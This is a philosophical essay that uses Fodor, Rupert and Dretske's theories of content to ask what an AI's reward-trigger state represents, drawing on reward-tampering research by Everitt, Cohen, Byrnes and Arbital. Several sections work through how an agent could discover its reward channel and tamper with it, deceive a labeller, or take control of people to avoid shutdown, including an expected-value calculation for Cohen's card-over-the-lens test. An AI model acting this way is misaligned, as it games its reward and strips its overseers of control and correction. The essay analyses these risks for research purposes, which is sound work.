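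The stored number is a better candidate for what S represents, because approvals and writes to memory both cause S through it. It fails only when we include the engineer who sets S directly, since the engineer's power to cause S doesn't depend on the number's. Then nothing satisfies Fodor's conditions, and the theory gives S no content. A write to memory therefore makes S neither true nor false, and there is no fact about whether the AI has met its objective. On the disjunctive reading, by contrast, the write gives the AI what it was pursuing.

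Fodor's condition, in the wording that Uslu quotes, covers only things that "actually cause" the symbol, so interference may matter only if it happens. If merely possible electrodes don't count, they don't change what most people's thoughts are about, because most people never have electrodes in their brains. S would similarly be about approval as long as nobody touched the memory, but it would lose that content at the first undetected interference, as it did with the stolen key.

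### Which causes to ignore

An electrode seems to be the wrong kind of cause to affect what a thought is about, and most of the replies try to explain why. The simplest reply counts only causes that act through the system's ordinary processing. A cow acts on a person through the eyes and the brain's processing of their signals, which an electrode bypasses. In Ruth's office, this restriction would exclude the direct write and the engineer but keep her approvals and the intruder's forgeries, which go through the network and the template. S would then be no harder to interpret than when forgery was the only kind of tampering.

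Ordinary processing is hard to define. If it is whatever usually happens, a faulty program that wrote a 1 every night would soon count as ordinary. If it is whatever comes in through an input channel, we have to say which parts of the machine are input channels. A network card typically delivers Ruth's message by writing it into memory, so her message and a directly written reward value both involve a write from outside the AI's program. Tampering can also come through a channel that everyone agrees is an input. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain sequences of moves with the ordinary controls. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) points out that a capable agent could use the bug to maximize its score directly.

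Everitt and colleagues define tampering partly in terms of what people want. The user assumes that certain conditions will hold, such as that the agent leaves the code of its reward program alone, and the agent tampers if it influences that program by making one of these conditions fail. They add that nobody could identify tampering from a standard Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent whose actions change the state of the world and earn rewards. In such a model, a memory slot is one more thing the agent can change, like a rock it can push. Engineers can use a definition that refers to a user's assumptions, but Fodor can't.

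Ordinary processing in a trained network could be defined as the processing that training kept because it led to better results. This definition doesn't mention anyone's intentions, and it might well separate the network's handling of messages from an intruder's write to memory. But it makes content depend on history, which Fodor's fourth condition rules out, and it amounts to a version of teleosemantics. It also doesn't help with Ruth's AI if somebody wrote the template by hand. The reply is more promising for brains, since psychologists may one day say which processes count as perception and reasoning, although they would have to do so without relying on what those processes represent.

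Fodor's condition applies to things that cause the symbol "qua" the kind of thing they are, meaning in virtue of being that kind of thing. The direct write causes S in virtue of putting a 1 in the slot, and its power to do that doesn't depend on approval. It doesn't cause S in virtue of being tampering, since the AI would react in the same way to a 1 that got there honestly. But if the "qua" clause excluded the write for that reason, it would also exclude Ruth's approvals, which work only by putting a 1 in the slot. The content of S would then be the stored number.

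Ted Warfield defended Fodor by proposing a new reading of one condition and adding another. Adams and Aizawa (1994), in *"X" Means X: Fodor/Warfield Semantics*, replied that neither change saves the theory. The added condition couldn't have helped with electrodes, because it makes the theory harder to satisfy, and the electrodes show that the theory is already too hard to satisfy. The new reading could help only if it let S be about approval even though the direct write doesn't depend on approval, and we would again need a principle that explains why the write doesn't matter.

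Uslu instead denies that electrodes and drugs are independent causes, calling them "pseudo-causes". On this view, a drug can set off a person's cow-symbol only because the person already knows what it is like to see a cow. Uslu compares the case of Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and, on one account, can imagine red only after she leaves and sees a tomato. The argument doesn't work for Ruth's AI, because on the day the engineers install it, before any message has arrived, a program could write a 1 in the slot and S would occur. The argument is more plausible for a state that a network acquired by training on approvals, since the state wouldn't exist without them. But that dependence is historical, and Uslu accepts that Fodor's condition concerns the present.

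Aytekin and Sayan (2010) raise a related objection about what they call wild causes. Milk makes people think of cows without sharing any relevant property with cows, so breaking the link from cows to the cow-symbol need not break the link from milk to it. Uslu replies that anything that causes the cow-symbol must have some connection with cows. If a car causes it, for instance, the person may have a childhood memory of a car and a cow. A deliberate write to Ruth's slot has such a connection with approval, because the intruder chose the slot where the results of approvals end up. But a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory from 0 to 1 would also cause S, and the ray has nothing to do with approval. Even where there is a connection, it doesn't follow that one link would fail if the other did.

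### Best test theory

We could count what has happened instead of asking what would happen if a link broke. Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, proposed that a mental term refers to the natural kind whose members are most efficient at causing it. He measures efficiency by the kind's success rate, which is the proportion of times its members caused the term in question, out of all the times they caused the thinker to use any mental term. Horses might cause only 5 per cent of someone's horse-thoughts, because conversations and trains of thought cause the rest. But when horses cause any thought in that person, it is nearly always a horse-thought, so their success rate may be 99 per cent. A person's heart contributes to every thought he has, but its success rate for any one term is tiny because it contributes equally to all the others.

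The following invented figures show how the theory would apply to Ruth's AI. The 50 approvals that didn't cause S arrived garbled and set off an error state instead.

| Cause | Times it caused any state | Times it caused S | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's approval | 1,000 | 950 | 0.95 |
| Direct write | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |

Approvals account for 950 of the 970 occurrences of S (about 98 per cent). But direct writes have the higher success rate, so on the raw figures S is about direct writes. Rupert adds that the highest rate should be significantly higher than the others, and suggests using statistical standards to decide. If writes worked only 95 per cent of the time, 20 successes in a row would happen about 36 per cent of the time, so the difference is not significant and S is not yet about either cause. After 59 successes in a row, that probability falls below 5 per cent, a common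 threshold for significance. An intruder could therefore change what S is about just by writing to the memory more often.

The limit to natural kinds might prevent this. For Rupert, a natural kind is any kind that is useful to a successful "non-intentional science", one that doesn't deal in things like beliefs and meanings. Direct writes to a memory slot probably don't qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests excluding microelectrodes in the same way, though it admits that LSD is a strong candidate for a natural kind. But Ruth's approval doesn't qualify either, because it is a judgment about a translation. The limit therefore prevents S from being about approvals as well as writes, and without the limit S can turn out to be about the writes. However, Rupert meant the theory only for natural kind terms whose reference doesn't depend on the thinker's intentions, such as, perhaps,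 an infant's earliest term for objects.

The encyclopedia also suggests that a drug might set off different symbols on different occasions, which would give it a low success rate for each. This answer would work for a program that corrupted the AI's memory at random, but not for one that always hit the same slot, as we would expect of deliberate tampering.

Until someone writes to the memory directly, direct writes have caused nothing, and Rupert stipulates a success rate of 0 in such cases. Setting aside questions about natural kinds, the trigger state would then be about approvals. This is the theory's quickest answer to the electrode objection, because merely possible electrodes don't appear in anyone's record. Rupert leaves open whether possible causes should sometimes count. If they never do, the trigger state of an AI whose memory anyone could overwrite has the same content as that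 of an AI with a secure memory, until someone overwrites the insecure memory.

### Rewriting the reward function

A direct write changes one number but not the rule that produces the numbers, so the AI still gets no 1 the next time Ruth rejects a translation. An intruder could instead change the program to store a 1 for every translation, and every 1 would then follow the program's rule.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The reward is set by a reward function, which takes information about the state of the world and returns a number. Everitt and colleagues use the term "reward function tampering" for interference with the function's code or its output, so it covers writing a reward value directly into memory as well as rewriting the function. They have a separate category for interference with the information that reaches the function.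 One of their examples of reward function tampering is a 1954 experiment by Olds and Milner, in which rats could press a button to stimulate the brain's pleasure centre through an electrode. The rats soon became addicted, and even forgot to eat and sleep.

Their main example is a small grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds. Two parameters, *d* and *r*, determine the reward at each step:

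reward = *d* × (diamonds in the goal area) + *r* × (rocks in the goal area)

The intended values are *d* = 1 and *r* = −1. Each parameter has a tile on the grid, and its value switches between 1 and −1 when the agent stands on the tile. At the start, the parameters reward rocks instead of diamonds, but they change to the intended values if the agent visits the user's tile. The user assumes the agent will not walk around the user or step on the parameter tiles.

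An agent that simply maximizes reward will set both parameters to 1 and gather everything. With one diamond and two rocks on the grid, it then receives a reward of 3 per step, while the intended reward function would give −1 for the same arrangement.

Everitt and colleagues consider removing the incentive through current-reward-function optimization, their name for a proposal Schmidhuber made in 2007. The agent imagines the results of its possible plans and scores them by its current reward function. Suppose xₜ is the state of the world at time t, and θₜ is the reward function's parameters at that time. A standard agent choosing at time k maximizes the sum of R(xₜ, θₜ) over later times, whereas the modified agent maximizes the sum of R(xₜ, θₖ). Changing the parameters can increase the first sum even if no rock or diamond moves, but it can't increase the second sum in that way, because the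 second sum always uses the parameters from time k.

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested the idea in a version of the grid where diamonds earn reward at first, but the agent can push a word to change what earns it. A standard agent quickly learned to tamper. The agent that used its current reward function collected less reward but was much better at gathering diamonds.

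When the function starts out wrong, the outcome depends on whether the agent considers how a new function would change its later behaviour. If it does, it foresees that a correction would stop it gathering rocks, so it avoids both the user and the parameter tiles, and gathers rocks. If it plans as though it will always follow its present function, it has no reason to avoid the user. The parameters then change to the intended values, and it gathers diamonds.

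Whether rewriting the reward function makes the old objective misfire or replaces it depends on the agent's design. A standard agent's objective concerns the number returned by whichever function is in force, both before and after the rewriting. Rewriting the function doesn't deceive this agent or change its objective, and may help the agent achieve it. If an agent scores plans by its current function, rewriting that function replaces the objective. Everitt and colleagues model such an agent as a series of decision-makers, one for each step, whose reward functions may differ. The new behaviour may be disastrous by the old function's standard, but the agent no longer applies that function. In the earlier experiment, an agent that pushed the word by accident could switch from diamonds to rocks.

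A third design, described by Everitt and colleagues, allows a misfire. The agent tries to maximize the reward function the user intends, and treats the data the user provides as evidence about it. False data could mislead the agent about what would satisfy its objective without changing the objective, which is close to the approval reading of S. On the grid, the agent goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows that the user's update is trustworthy, and doesn't learn from a source it knows to be untrustworthy. But it never observes the intended rewards, so it can't learn from experience how the data relate to them. The designers have to specify that relationship, and if they assume that the data come from a user acting rationally, that may not hold for data the agent has tampered with.

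If the intruder changes the template so that it accepts only messages the AI sends to itself, Ruth's approvals no longer cause S. On Fodor's theory, S is then no longer about approval, and the AI makes no mistake when its own messages set S off. Under best test theory without the limit to natural kinds, S would keep its old content for a while, because past approvals still count towards a success rate. The content would change once the AI's own messages had a significantly better record.

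If the engineers rewrote the program to correct a fault, either theory would treat their change like the intruder's. The rock-gathering agent likewise avoided both the user and the parameter tiles, because either could replace its existing function. The user's assumptions about what the agent would do make one change a correction and the other tampering.

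## A reward number seen through a camera

Ruth's AI had no view about where its reward came from, but a more capable agent could form and test hypotheses about this. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that such an agent can never separate the message it receives from what the message is about. Their argument concerns the intermediary, the kind of competing cause that is present even without tampering.

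Cohen explains the argument at length in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is as good as it could be. People want an AI to raise this number. They point a camera at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent learns how its actions change the number and chooses the ones that raise it. Nobody could build such a box, but imagining one means that if the agent still goes wrong, the cause isn't people misjudging how good the world is.

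The interviewer asked why we couldn't just tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen replied that he has seen no convincing way to turn text into a program that chooses actions according to the text's meaning, though he doesn't think it is impossible. Some physical system therefore has to carry the reward number to the agent.

The agent can explain its rewards in at least two ways: the reward is the number the box displays (the box hypothesis), or it is the number the camera sees (the camera hypothesis). Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, after the problem of distal content in philosophy. They correspond roughly to the approval reading and the signal reading of S. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a case closer to Ruth's office, in which a human operator types the reward at a keyboard. The agent may think the reward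 is the operator's satisfaction, or whatever number somebody types.

### A card in front of the lens

Suppose the agent begins with a probability of 0.9 for the box hypothesis and 0.1 for the camera hypothesis (all figures here are invented). After each reward, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of that reward under that hypothesis, then rescales the two so that they add up to 1. In ordinary use, if the box displays 0.4, the camera also shows 0.4, so both hypotheses predict a reward of 0.4. The agent therefore multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, and rescaling brings them back to 0.9 and 0.1, however many ordinary rewards it receives.

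Now the agent writes "1" on a card and holds it in front of the lens while the box displays 0.4. The agent receives a reward of 1. If we allow a 1 in 1,000 chance of a glitch, this reward had a probability of 0.001 under the box hypothesis and 0.999 under the camera hypothesis.

Box: 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009

Camera: 0.1 × 0.999 = 0.0999

Dividing each figure by their sum, 0.1008, gives a probability of about 0.009 for the box and 0.991 for the camera, so a single trial has overturned odds of nine to one in favor of the box. A second trial with the same result would reduce the probability of the box hypothesis to about 1 in 110,000.

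No trial could favour the box in the same way. It would have to give the agent the box's number as its reward while the camera recorded a different one, but the box's number can reach the agent only through the camera.

The camera hypothesis could also be refuted. Cohen mentions a further hypothesis, that the reward is the number sent down a wire after the program has read the image. If a technician cut into the wire and sent a 1 while the camera recorded 0.4, the reward would be 1 and the camera hypothesis would fail. But no observation can refute the hypothesis that Cohen and colleagues state in their summary, that the sending of the reward itself satisfied people, because somebody or something has sent every reward the agent observes.

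One of the interviewers suggested holding up cards during training and telling the agent that those rewards are not real. Cohen pointed out that if people pressed a button to mark each false reward, the camera hypothesis could be revised so that the reward is what the camera sees unless somebody has pressed the button. The revised hypothesis fits the training as well as the box hypothesis does, but it is more complicated, so an agent that prefers simple hypotheses would give it a lower probability. Cohen thought it was worth investigating whether enough complications of this kind could stop an agent from considering the camera hypothesis at all.

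It is less clear that the card settles what the agent's objective is about. Suppose a man who wants a warm house holds a match under his thermometer. The reading rises while the room stays cold, so he learns that the reading depends on the bulb, but this doesn't show him that he wanted a hot bulb. Similarly, the card shows the agent what determines the number it receives. The agent should then interfere with the camera only if it wants the number.

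Cohen answers that an agent that has to work out its task as it goes along must treat some observations as information about its goal. For example, an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games has to look at the score. Cohen calls such observations "reward". For him, saying that an agent believes reward comes from winning at chess is the same as saying that it just wants to win at chess.

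But an agent can use an observation as evidence about its goal without having that observation as its goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes a reinforcement learner, which tries to predict its reward, from an "observation-utility agent", which scores outcomes with an estimate of what people value. If the second kind of agent saw a card in front of the lens, it could conclude that the camera had become unreliable. However, its designers have to supply the assumptions behind this estimate, and *Embedded Agency* concedes that specifying the goal remains a problem. Cohen and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for an agent designed to pursue only reward. Its objective was already about the number it receives when it put 0.9 on the box, and the trial corrected its belief about where that number comes from.

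### When an agent would run the test

In the interview, Cohen lists six assumptions behind the prediction that an advanced agent will tamper with its reward:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so recognizes when information is worth paying for.
3. It doesn't start out regarding the box hypothesis as far more plausible than the camera hypothesis.
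4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. Some course of action open to it would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat less capable opponents, including people, if winning is possible.

A small calculation shows how the second, third and fourth work together. Suppose ordinary work earns the agent 0.6 per step, covering the lens would earn it 1 per step if the camera hypothesis is true, and the trial means giving up one step's work. If the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 0.1, the trial has a 0.1 chance of revealing a way to gain an extra 0.4 on every later step, so its expected benefit is 0.04 per remaining step. The total exceeds the 0.6 given up if more than 15 steps remain, so an agent that cares only about its next five rewards shouldn't run the trial. If the agent gave the hypothesis a probability of one in a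 billion, more than 1.5 billion steps would have to remain.

Cohen thinks a chess program would be in roughly this last position. "I get reward when I win" is a much simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on planet Earth that simulates a chess game and issues a reward when it evaluates the game as won. The program's only actions are chess moves, so it is hard to see how it could test which hypothesis is true. For an agent that already needs a detailed model of computers, cameras and people, the camera hypothesis adds little complexity.

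After a successful trial, the agent would still have to keep the card in place. People who noticed the card would remove it or turn the agent off, so Cohen expects an agent with long-term aims to try to take control of anything that might interfere, including people. The interviewer objected that changing a value in its own memory would surely be easier for the agent. Cohen agreed that it might be, but said the agent would still expect people to shut it down the next day, so it would need the same control over them.

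Cohen and Hutter propose a pessimistic agent that would leave the lens alone even though it hadn't ruled out the camera hypothesis. The agent ranks its models of the world by probability and takes as many from the top as it needs for their combined probability to exceed a threshold, β. It then judges each plan by whichever of these models is worst for that plan. With β = 0.95 and our original probabilities, the agent keeps both models. Ordinary work earns 0.6 per step in either. Covering the lens earns 1 in the camera model but only 0.4 in the box model, assuming the box's number stays at 0.4 while the agent neglects its work. The worst case is 0.4 for covering the lens and 0.6 for working, so the agent keeps working. It doesn't run the trial either, because in the box model the trial wastes a step.

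The result depends on the threshold β. If the camera hypothesis had a probability of 0.9 and β were 0.8, the agent would consider only the camera model and would cover the lens. Cohen and Hutter argue informally and don't claim to have settled the matter. Still, their proposal shows that an agent could behave as people want without ever deciding which hypothesis is true. Its objective might not be definitely about either the box or the camera, and this would do no harm as long as the agent gave the box hypothesis enough weight.

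### The dog and the retinal image

Philosophers met the same difficulty in perception, where a theory of content has to explain why the dog-symbol is about the dog and not the pattern on the retina. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that specifying normal conditions doesn't help, because the pattern is present in normal conditions too.

Asymmetric dependence gives the wrong answer if there is only one pattern. Suppose, unrealistically, that dogs cause the symbol only by producing a single pattern on the retina. If the pattern stopped causing the symbol, dogs would stop causing it too. But if dogs changed their appearance and no longer produced the pattern, the pattern would still cause the symbol whenever something else produced it. The link from dogs to the symbol therefore depends on the link from the pattern, and not the other way round. This dependence holds at a given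 time, as Fodor requires, so by his conditions the symbol means the pattern rather than dogs.

The same argument applies to the number on the box. Let S be the state by which the agent registers a reward of 1. If the program stopped reading images, neither the number on the box nor its image could cause S. If someone covered the lens with a card, the box could no longer cause S, but an image of a "1" still could. For S to be about the number on the box, the box would have to keep causing S after images had stopped doing so, which is impossible with a single camera. No choice of where to break each link would therefore make S about the box, whereas in the case of the forged message the answer depended on that choice.

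The program turns the image into text, and the text could cause S even if images couldn't, so by the same reasoning S is about the text rather than the image. Repeating the argument makes S about the signal on the wire, and then about whatever comes last before S.

The agent's trial with the card breaks the link from the box to the image and leaves the rest of the chain intact, which is one of the changes we must consider under Fodor's theory. But Fodor's conditions concern what would happen if the link broke, whether or not anyone breaks it. On his theory, S was never about the box, even while the agent thought the box hypothesis was nine times as likely as the alternative.

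Theories that rely on probabilities alone also tend to favour nearer causes. Suppose the image matches the number on the box 99 per cent of the time, S matches the image 99 per cent of the time, and errors at the two stages are independent and never cancel out. Then S matches the box about 98 per cent of the time. In general, if the box affects S only through the image, S can't carry more information about the box than about the image. On a theory where S represents the cause it correlates with best, S would therefore never represent the box rather than the image, except perhaps in a tie.

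### Many routes to a dog

Fodor's 1990 reply to this problem was that indefinitely many sensory routes lead from dogs to the dog-symbol. People recognize dogs from the front and from behind, by their bark, and by their scratching at the door. The symbol can't mean any one of these sensory patterns, because dogs would still cause the symbol if that pattern no longer did. Saying that it means the disjunction of all the patterns would require a list we could never finish, and the items on it seem to have nothing in common except their connection with dogs.

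This reply is much weaker for an agent with one reward channel. It partly works for pixels, since a "1" on the box produces different images in morning light and lamplight, or if somebody nudges the camera. But the program that reads the digits turns all of these images into the same text. Fodor's reply might therefore rule out that S is about any particular arrangement of pixels, but it doesn't rule out that S is about the text. The reply works only if the routes stay separate until they reach the symbol. That may be true of dogs and brains, but engineers who build a reward channel deliberately bring the routes together before they reach S, as happens at the stored number in Ruth's AI.

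Suppose the engineers add a second channel. A loudspeaker reads out the number on the box, a microphone picks it up, and either the image or the sound of a "1" is enough to cause S.

| Change | Can the box still cause S? | Can the image? | Can the sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program ignores images | Yes, by sound | No | Yes |
| The program ignores sounds | Yes, by image | Yes | No |
| A card covers the lens and the loudspeaker fails | No | Yes | Yes |
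| The program ignores both | No | No | No |

The text is no longer automatically the content of S, provided the program handles images and sounds separately. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, relaxing the assumption of a single pattern changes the problem without solving it. If we break the box's link to S by covering the lens and silencing the loudspeaker, images and sounds can still cause S. If we stop images from causing S, the box and sounds still can, and if we stop sounds, the box and images still can. There is no single link that all the others depend on, so by Fodor's conditions S has no content. The encyclopedia concludes that the theory may apply to few of the symbols we acquire through the senses.

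A defender of Fodor can do better by breaking the box's link at the program, as in the last row, so that the links from images and sounds break too. Since the box can still cause S when either channel is lost on its own, its link then looks like the fundamental one. With a single camera, it could not come out as fundamental however we broke the links. But the defender still has to rule out that S means "image or sound". If neither images nor sounds could cause S, the box couldn't either, while the card and the broken loudspeaker stop only the box from causing S. Fodor could dismiss the corresponding disjunction for dogs because it has no end, but this agent's disjunction has two members, and a few more sensors would make it only slightly longer.

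The distance problem also affects causal theories other than Fodor's, and the encyclopedia cites discussions of it by Neander (2013), Schulte (2018), and Artiga and Sebastián (2020). One common proposal is that the neurons have the function of registering dogs rather than retinal patterns, because dogs matter to the animal. This is plausible for a rabbit, whose survival depends on avoiding dogs. It is less plausible for a trained AI, because training acts on the number, and a person's judgment affects training only through that number.

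We might look instead at how the system processes its input. A white shirt looks white in both sunlight and lamplight, although the light reaching the eye is very different, because the visual system corrects for the illumination. The resulting state tracks the shirt more closely than the light, which gives us some reason to say that the state is about the shirt. Engineers could do something similar for the box by giving the agent a depth sensor and having it ignore digits too close to the lens. A card would then no longer cause S, and S would track the box more closely than the image.

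But somebody could still put a replica of the box at the right distance, and the agent would register the replica's number. S might then be about the box or a replica, which is the disjunction problem again. Correcting for distance makes S about something in the room, but it doesn't settle which thing.

### Wanting the button pressed

Cohen thinks the objective of an agent that tests its hypotheses moves from the box towards the agent's own input. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of reinforcement learning agents, thinks the objective could settle on an event in between. His *Reward button alignment* (2025) describes an agent that receives reward when a person presses a button on a wall. Byrnes expects that, with the right training, the agent would come to want the person to press the button. The person could then promise to press it in return for a working app or a better solar cell.

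The explanation depends on how the agent chooses its plans. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes distinguishes the reward function from a learned value function, which the agent uses to judge plans before it carries them out. After the agent acts, the reward it receives adjusts the value function. The two functions can differ in situations the agent hasn't met. Byrnes gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking it would be rewarding.

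The agent has to experience some rewards from the button, because hearing about it wouldn't adjust the value function. It also has to see the presses, perhaps through a video feed. A visible press comes immediately before every reward, so the learning process credits the press, and the agent comes to value it. Byrnes would first remove any competing sources of motivation. He insists that wanting the button pressed differs from wanting reward, just as wanting to eat when hungry differs from wanting whatever reward eating produces in the brain.

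He also calls the whole scheme "a terrible plan", because a sufficiently capable agent would seize the button. Its next step is hard to predict. It might force people to press the button, or it might build a robot to press it. This is an example of the disjunction problem. A person made every press in training, so the training doesn't determine whether the agent values a person's press or any press at all.

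One commenter on the post doubted that a smarter agent would keep wanting the button pressed. It might instead try to put itself directly into the state that a press produces, or into a more extreme version that no press could produce. The commenter compared this to a drug user looking for an even better drug. On this view, the agent's objective comes to be about its own internal state rather than the button or the wire behind it.

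Byrnes replied that an agent that keeps learning would correct such mistakes. If it came to value red buttons in general, it would press some others, get no reward and soon lose interest in all but the real one. Byrnes accepted that the commenter's agent might connect a new button of its own to its reward channel. He thought security measures could prevent this for a while, but not once the agent became superintelligent.

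Byrnes's reply works well against the other red buttons but not against the wire. Pressing the wrong button brings no reward, so the agent learns that it was wrong. Sending a signal down the wire does bring reward, so the same learning process would teach the agent to value the wire. Byrnes's agent stays with the button only if it never tries the wire, either because security measures stop it or because its value function gives it no reason to. Cohen's agent treats the source of its reward as an open question and will accept some loss of reward to find the answer. Much of the disagreement about what an advanced agent would want depends on whether it judges plans by the reward it predicts or by values it has already learned.

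Even if the agent never tries tampering with the wire, we still need to explain why it would value the button press and not the video of the press. Suppose it plays itself a recording of a finger on the button. With Cohen's box, a false image was enough to produce a reward, because the reward came through the camera. In Byrnes's arrangement, the video and the reward reach the agent by separate routes, so the recording brings no reward and the agent would learn not to value recordings. Tampering with the wire would bring a reward without the usual video. The press itself normally produces both, which gives us a reason to say that the agent's objective is about the press.

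The same reasoning does not show that the objective is about Ruth's approval. If a robot arm under the agent's control pressed her button, the video would show a press and the reward would arrive, even though Ruth had not approved anything. The two routes branch at the button, so comparing them can expose only tampering that happens after that point. To connect the objective to her judgment in this way, engineers would need a third route that branches off before the button, such as a conversation in which the agent asks Ruth what she thought of the translation.

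## A labelling button, with honest training and later tampering

Ruth's AI could receive forged messages from its first day. Engineers who train an AI in a laboratory can often ensure that every training signal is honest, so tampering becomes possible only when the AI is in use. Several philosophers think that a state gets its content from its history. If they are right, honest training might make the AI's trigger state about approval, and a later tampered signal would make that state falsely represent that approval had been given.

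### A strawberry on a pedestal

*Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes an AI whose task is to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. To teach it the task, one person places various objects on the pedestal, and a second person, the labeller, presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. After training, the AI produces its own objects, perhaps with further feedback from the labeller.

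The AI might then make a plastic strawberry that fools the labeller, or a small robot that runs over and presses the button. If the AI checks either result, it will count it as a success because the button was pressed. Adding a third person with an override button only gives the AI another person to deceive or bypass.

The plastic strawberry deceives the labeller, but she still approves it, so only the robot tampers with the signal. Let S be the state that forms in this AI during training and registers success, and suppose that both the webcam picture and the button's signal affect S. If S occurs in all three of the following cases, whether it is true in each case depends on its content.

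| What S is about | Real strawberry, labeller presses | Plastic strawberry fools the labeller | Robot presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strawberry on the pedestal | True | False | False |
| The labeller's approval | True | True | False |
| Approval or tampering | True | True | True |
| A press of the button | True | True | True |

If training contained no mistakes, every success was a first-column case, and S was true on all four readings.

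### A slip of the finger

Arbital argues that mistakes in the labels favour concepts closer to the button. In its example, the labeller slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf as a strawberry. Suppose this happens once in 100 scenes, 40 of which contain a real strawberry, and she makes no other mistakes. "There is a strawberry" and "the labeller thinks there is a strawberry" then each match 99 of the labels, while "something pressed the button" matches all 100. If one of the 40 strawberries were instead plastic and fooled her, the three concepts would match 98, 99 and 100 labels respectively.

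As with the camera and the box, the nearer cause already reflects the farther causes that influenced it. A concept of what makes the button go down therefore covers strawberries, while a concept of strawberries can't cover banana peels.

We can estimate how much a single wrong label should matter to a learner. Suppose the strawberry hypothesis allows for a wrong label 1 per cent of the time. It then gives the exact sequence of 100 labels, including the one mistake, a probability of 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.0037. If the AI can see everything that leads to a press, the button hypothesis gives the same sequence a probability of 1, so the labels favour the button hypothesis by about 270 to 1.

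The button hypothesis's 270-fold advantage is smaller than it sounds. A standard way to favour simple hypotheses is to halve a hypothesis's starting probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. Since 270 is a little more than 2⁸, about eight extra bits would cancel this advantage, and describing a person, a floor and a button probably takes far more. But with 10,000 labels and 100 slips, the advantage grows to about 808 bits. The button hypothesis also needs few extra bits, as the camera hypothesis did, if the AI already has a detailed model of people. Arbital warns that the problem might therefore appear only after development, when an AI that once understood just strawberries comes to understand the labeller too.

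The calculation assumes that the AI has evidence about what happens near the button. If it sees only the pedestal, a press for a scarf is equally unlikely under both hypotheses, and the advantage disappears. Concepts nearer the button therefore fit the labels at least as well as concepts farther away, but they fit better only if the AI can learn what causes the mistakes.

A better fit doesn't settle what S is about, and neither did the card in front of the lens. The AI could treat the scarf as the labeller's mistake if S were already about strawberries or approval. But we still need to explain how training could have given S that content.

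### Dretske's learning period

Dretske proposed that a state gets its content during a learning period. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a teacher who, in good viewing conditions, trains a student to distinguish real dogs from foxes, stuffed dogs and papier-mâché dogs. Training ends once the student's state has acquired the function of responding to dogs. If a fox later causes that state, the student has made a mistake.

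On this account, the labeller's honest presses give S the function of registering her approval. When the robot presses the button months later, S is false and the AI's objective is unmet. The history of training therefore helps determine what S represents, which Fodor's theory did not allow because it relies on asymmetric dependence between present causal links. However, Dretske's original standard requires a probability of 1, and a single slip of the finger would keep the presses from meeting it, so the learning period would have to be free of accidents as well as tampering.

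One of Fodor's two main objections in 1984 was that there is no principled way to say when learning ends. Children use a word both correctly and incorrectly for a long time before they settle on its correct use, and people may never stop learning. This objection is weaker for an AI whose engineers stop training on a particular day and don't change its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) after that. But if the AI keeps learning in use, the robot's button presses become part of its training.

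Fodor's other objection is harder to answer. Suppose the student sees a fox just after training ends, and the fox causes her dog-state. If she had seen the fox during training, it would have caused the state then too. So we could equally well say that she learned to recognize dogs or foxes, in which case she has made no mistake. Similarly, if a robot had pressed the strawberry button during training, S would have occurred. So we need a reason to say that the AI learned to register approval, rather than approval or tampering.

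Arbital's *Environmental goals* sets out a toy problem with this structure, in which an AI has to put an apricot on a plate. In a simplified version, E₁ is 1 if there is an apricot on the plate and 0 if there isn't, and E₂ is 1 if the AI has interfered with the reward channel. The reward R is 1 if either E₁ or E₂ is 1. During training, the engineers restrict the AI's actions, for example by limiting each number in its output to between 0 and 0.5, so that E₂ is always 0. Two rules then fit every trial:

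R = E₁

R = 1 if E₁ = 1 or E₂ = 1

When the engineers lift the restriction, only the second rule still holds. Arbital hasn't tested the problem, but expects an AI trained by current methods to learn to interfere if that were the easier way to get reward. Interference would have produced reward throughout training, though it never happened. *Naturalizing Semantics*, a study of Fodor and Dretske, likewise concludes that Dretske's appeal to learning does not make misrepresentation possible.

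By 1986 Dretske was worried about a different ambiguity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains with his example of ocean bacteria. Oxygen harms these bacteria, and tiny magnets inside them point towards magnetic north, which leads them down to sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can kill them by leading them upwards. This seems to be a case of misrepresentation if the internal magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Even if the bacteria could also detect the sediment by its darkness, the function might be to indicate "magnetic north or reduced light".

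Dretske's answer to the bacteria case was that a creature represents the more distant thing only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect it, so that no fixed list of nearer signs could be what it represents. An AI with frozen weights and one button doesn't meet this condition. One that kept learning might come to recognize the labeller's approval from a nod or an email, but later tampering counts as error only if the learning period has ended. It would be hard for the same AI to meet both requirements. Dretske himself seems to have dropped the ability to go on learning as a general condition by 1988.

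### What training selected

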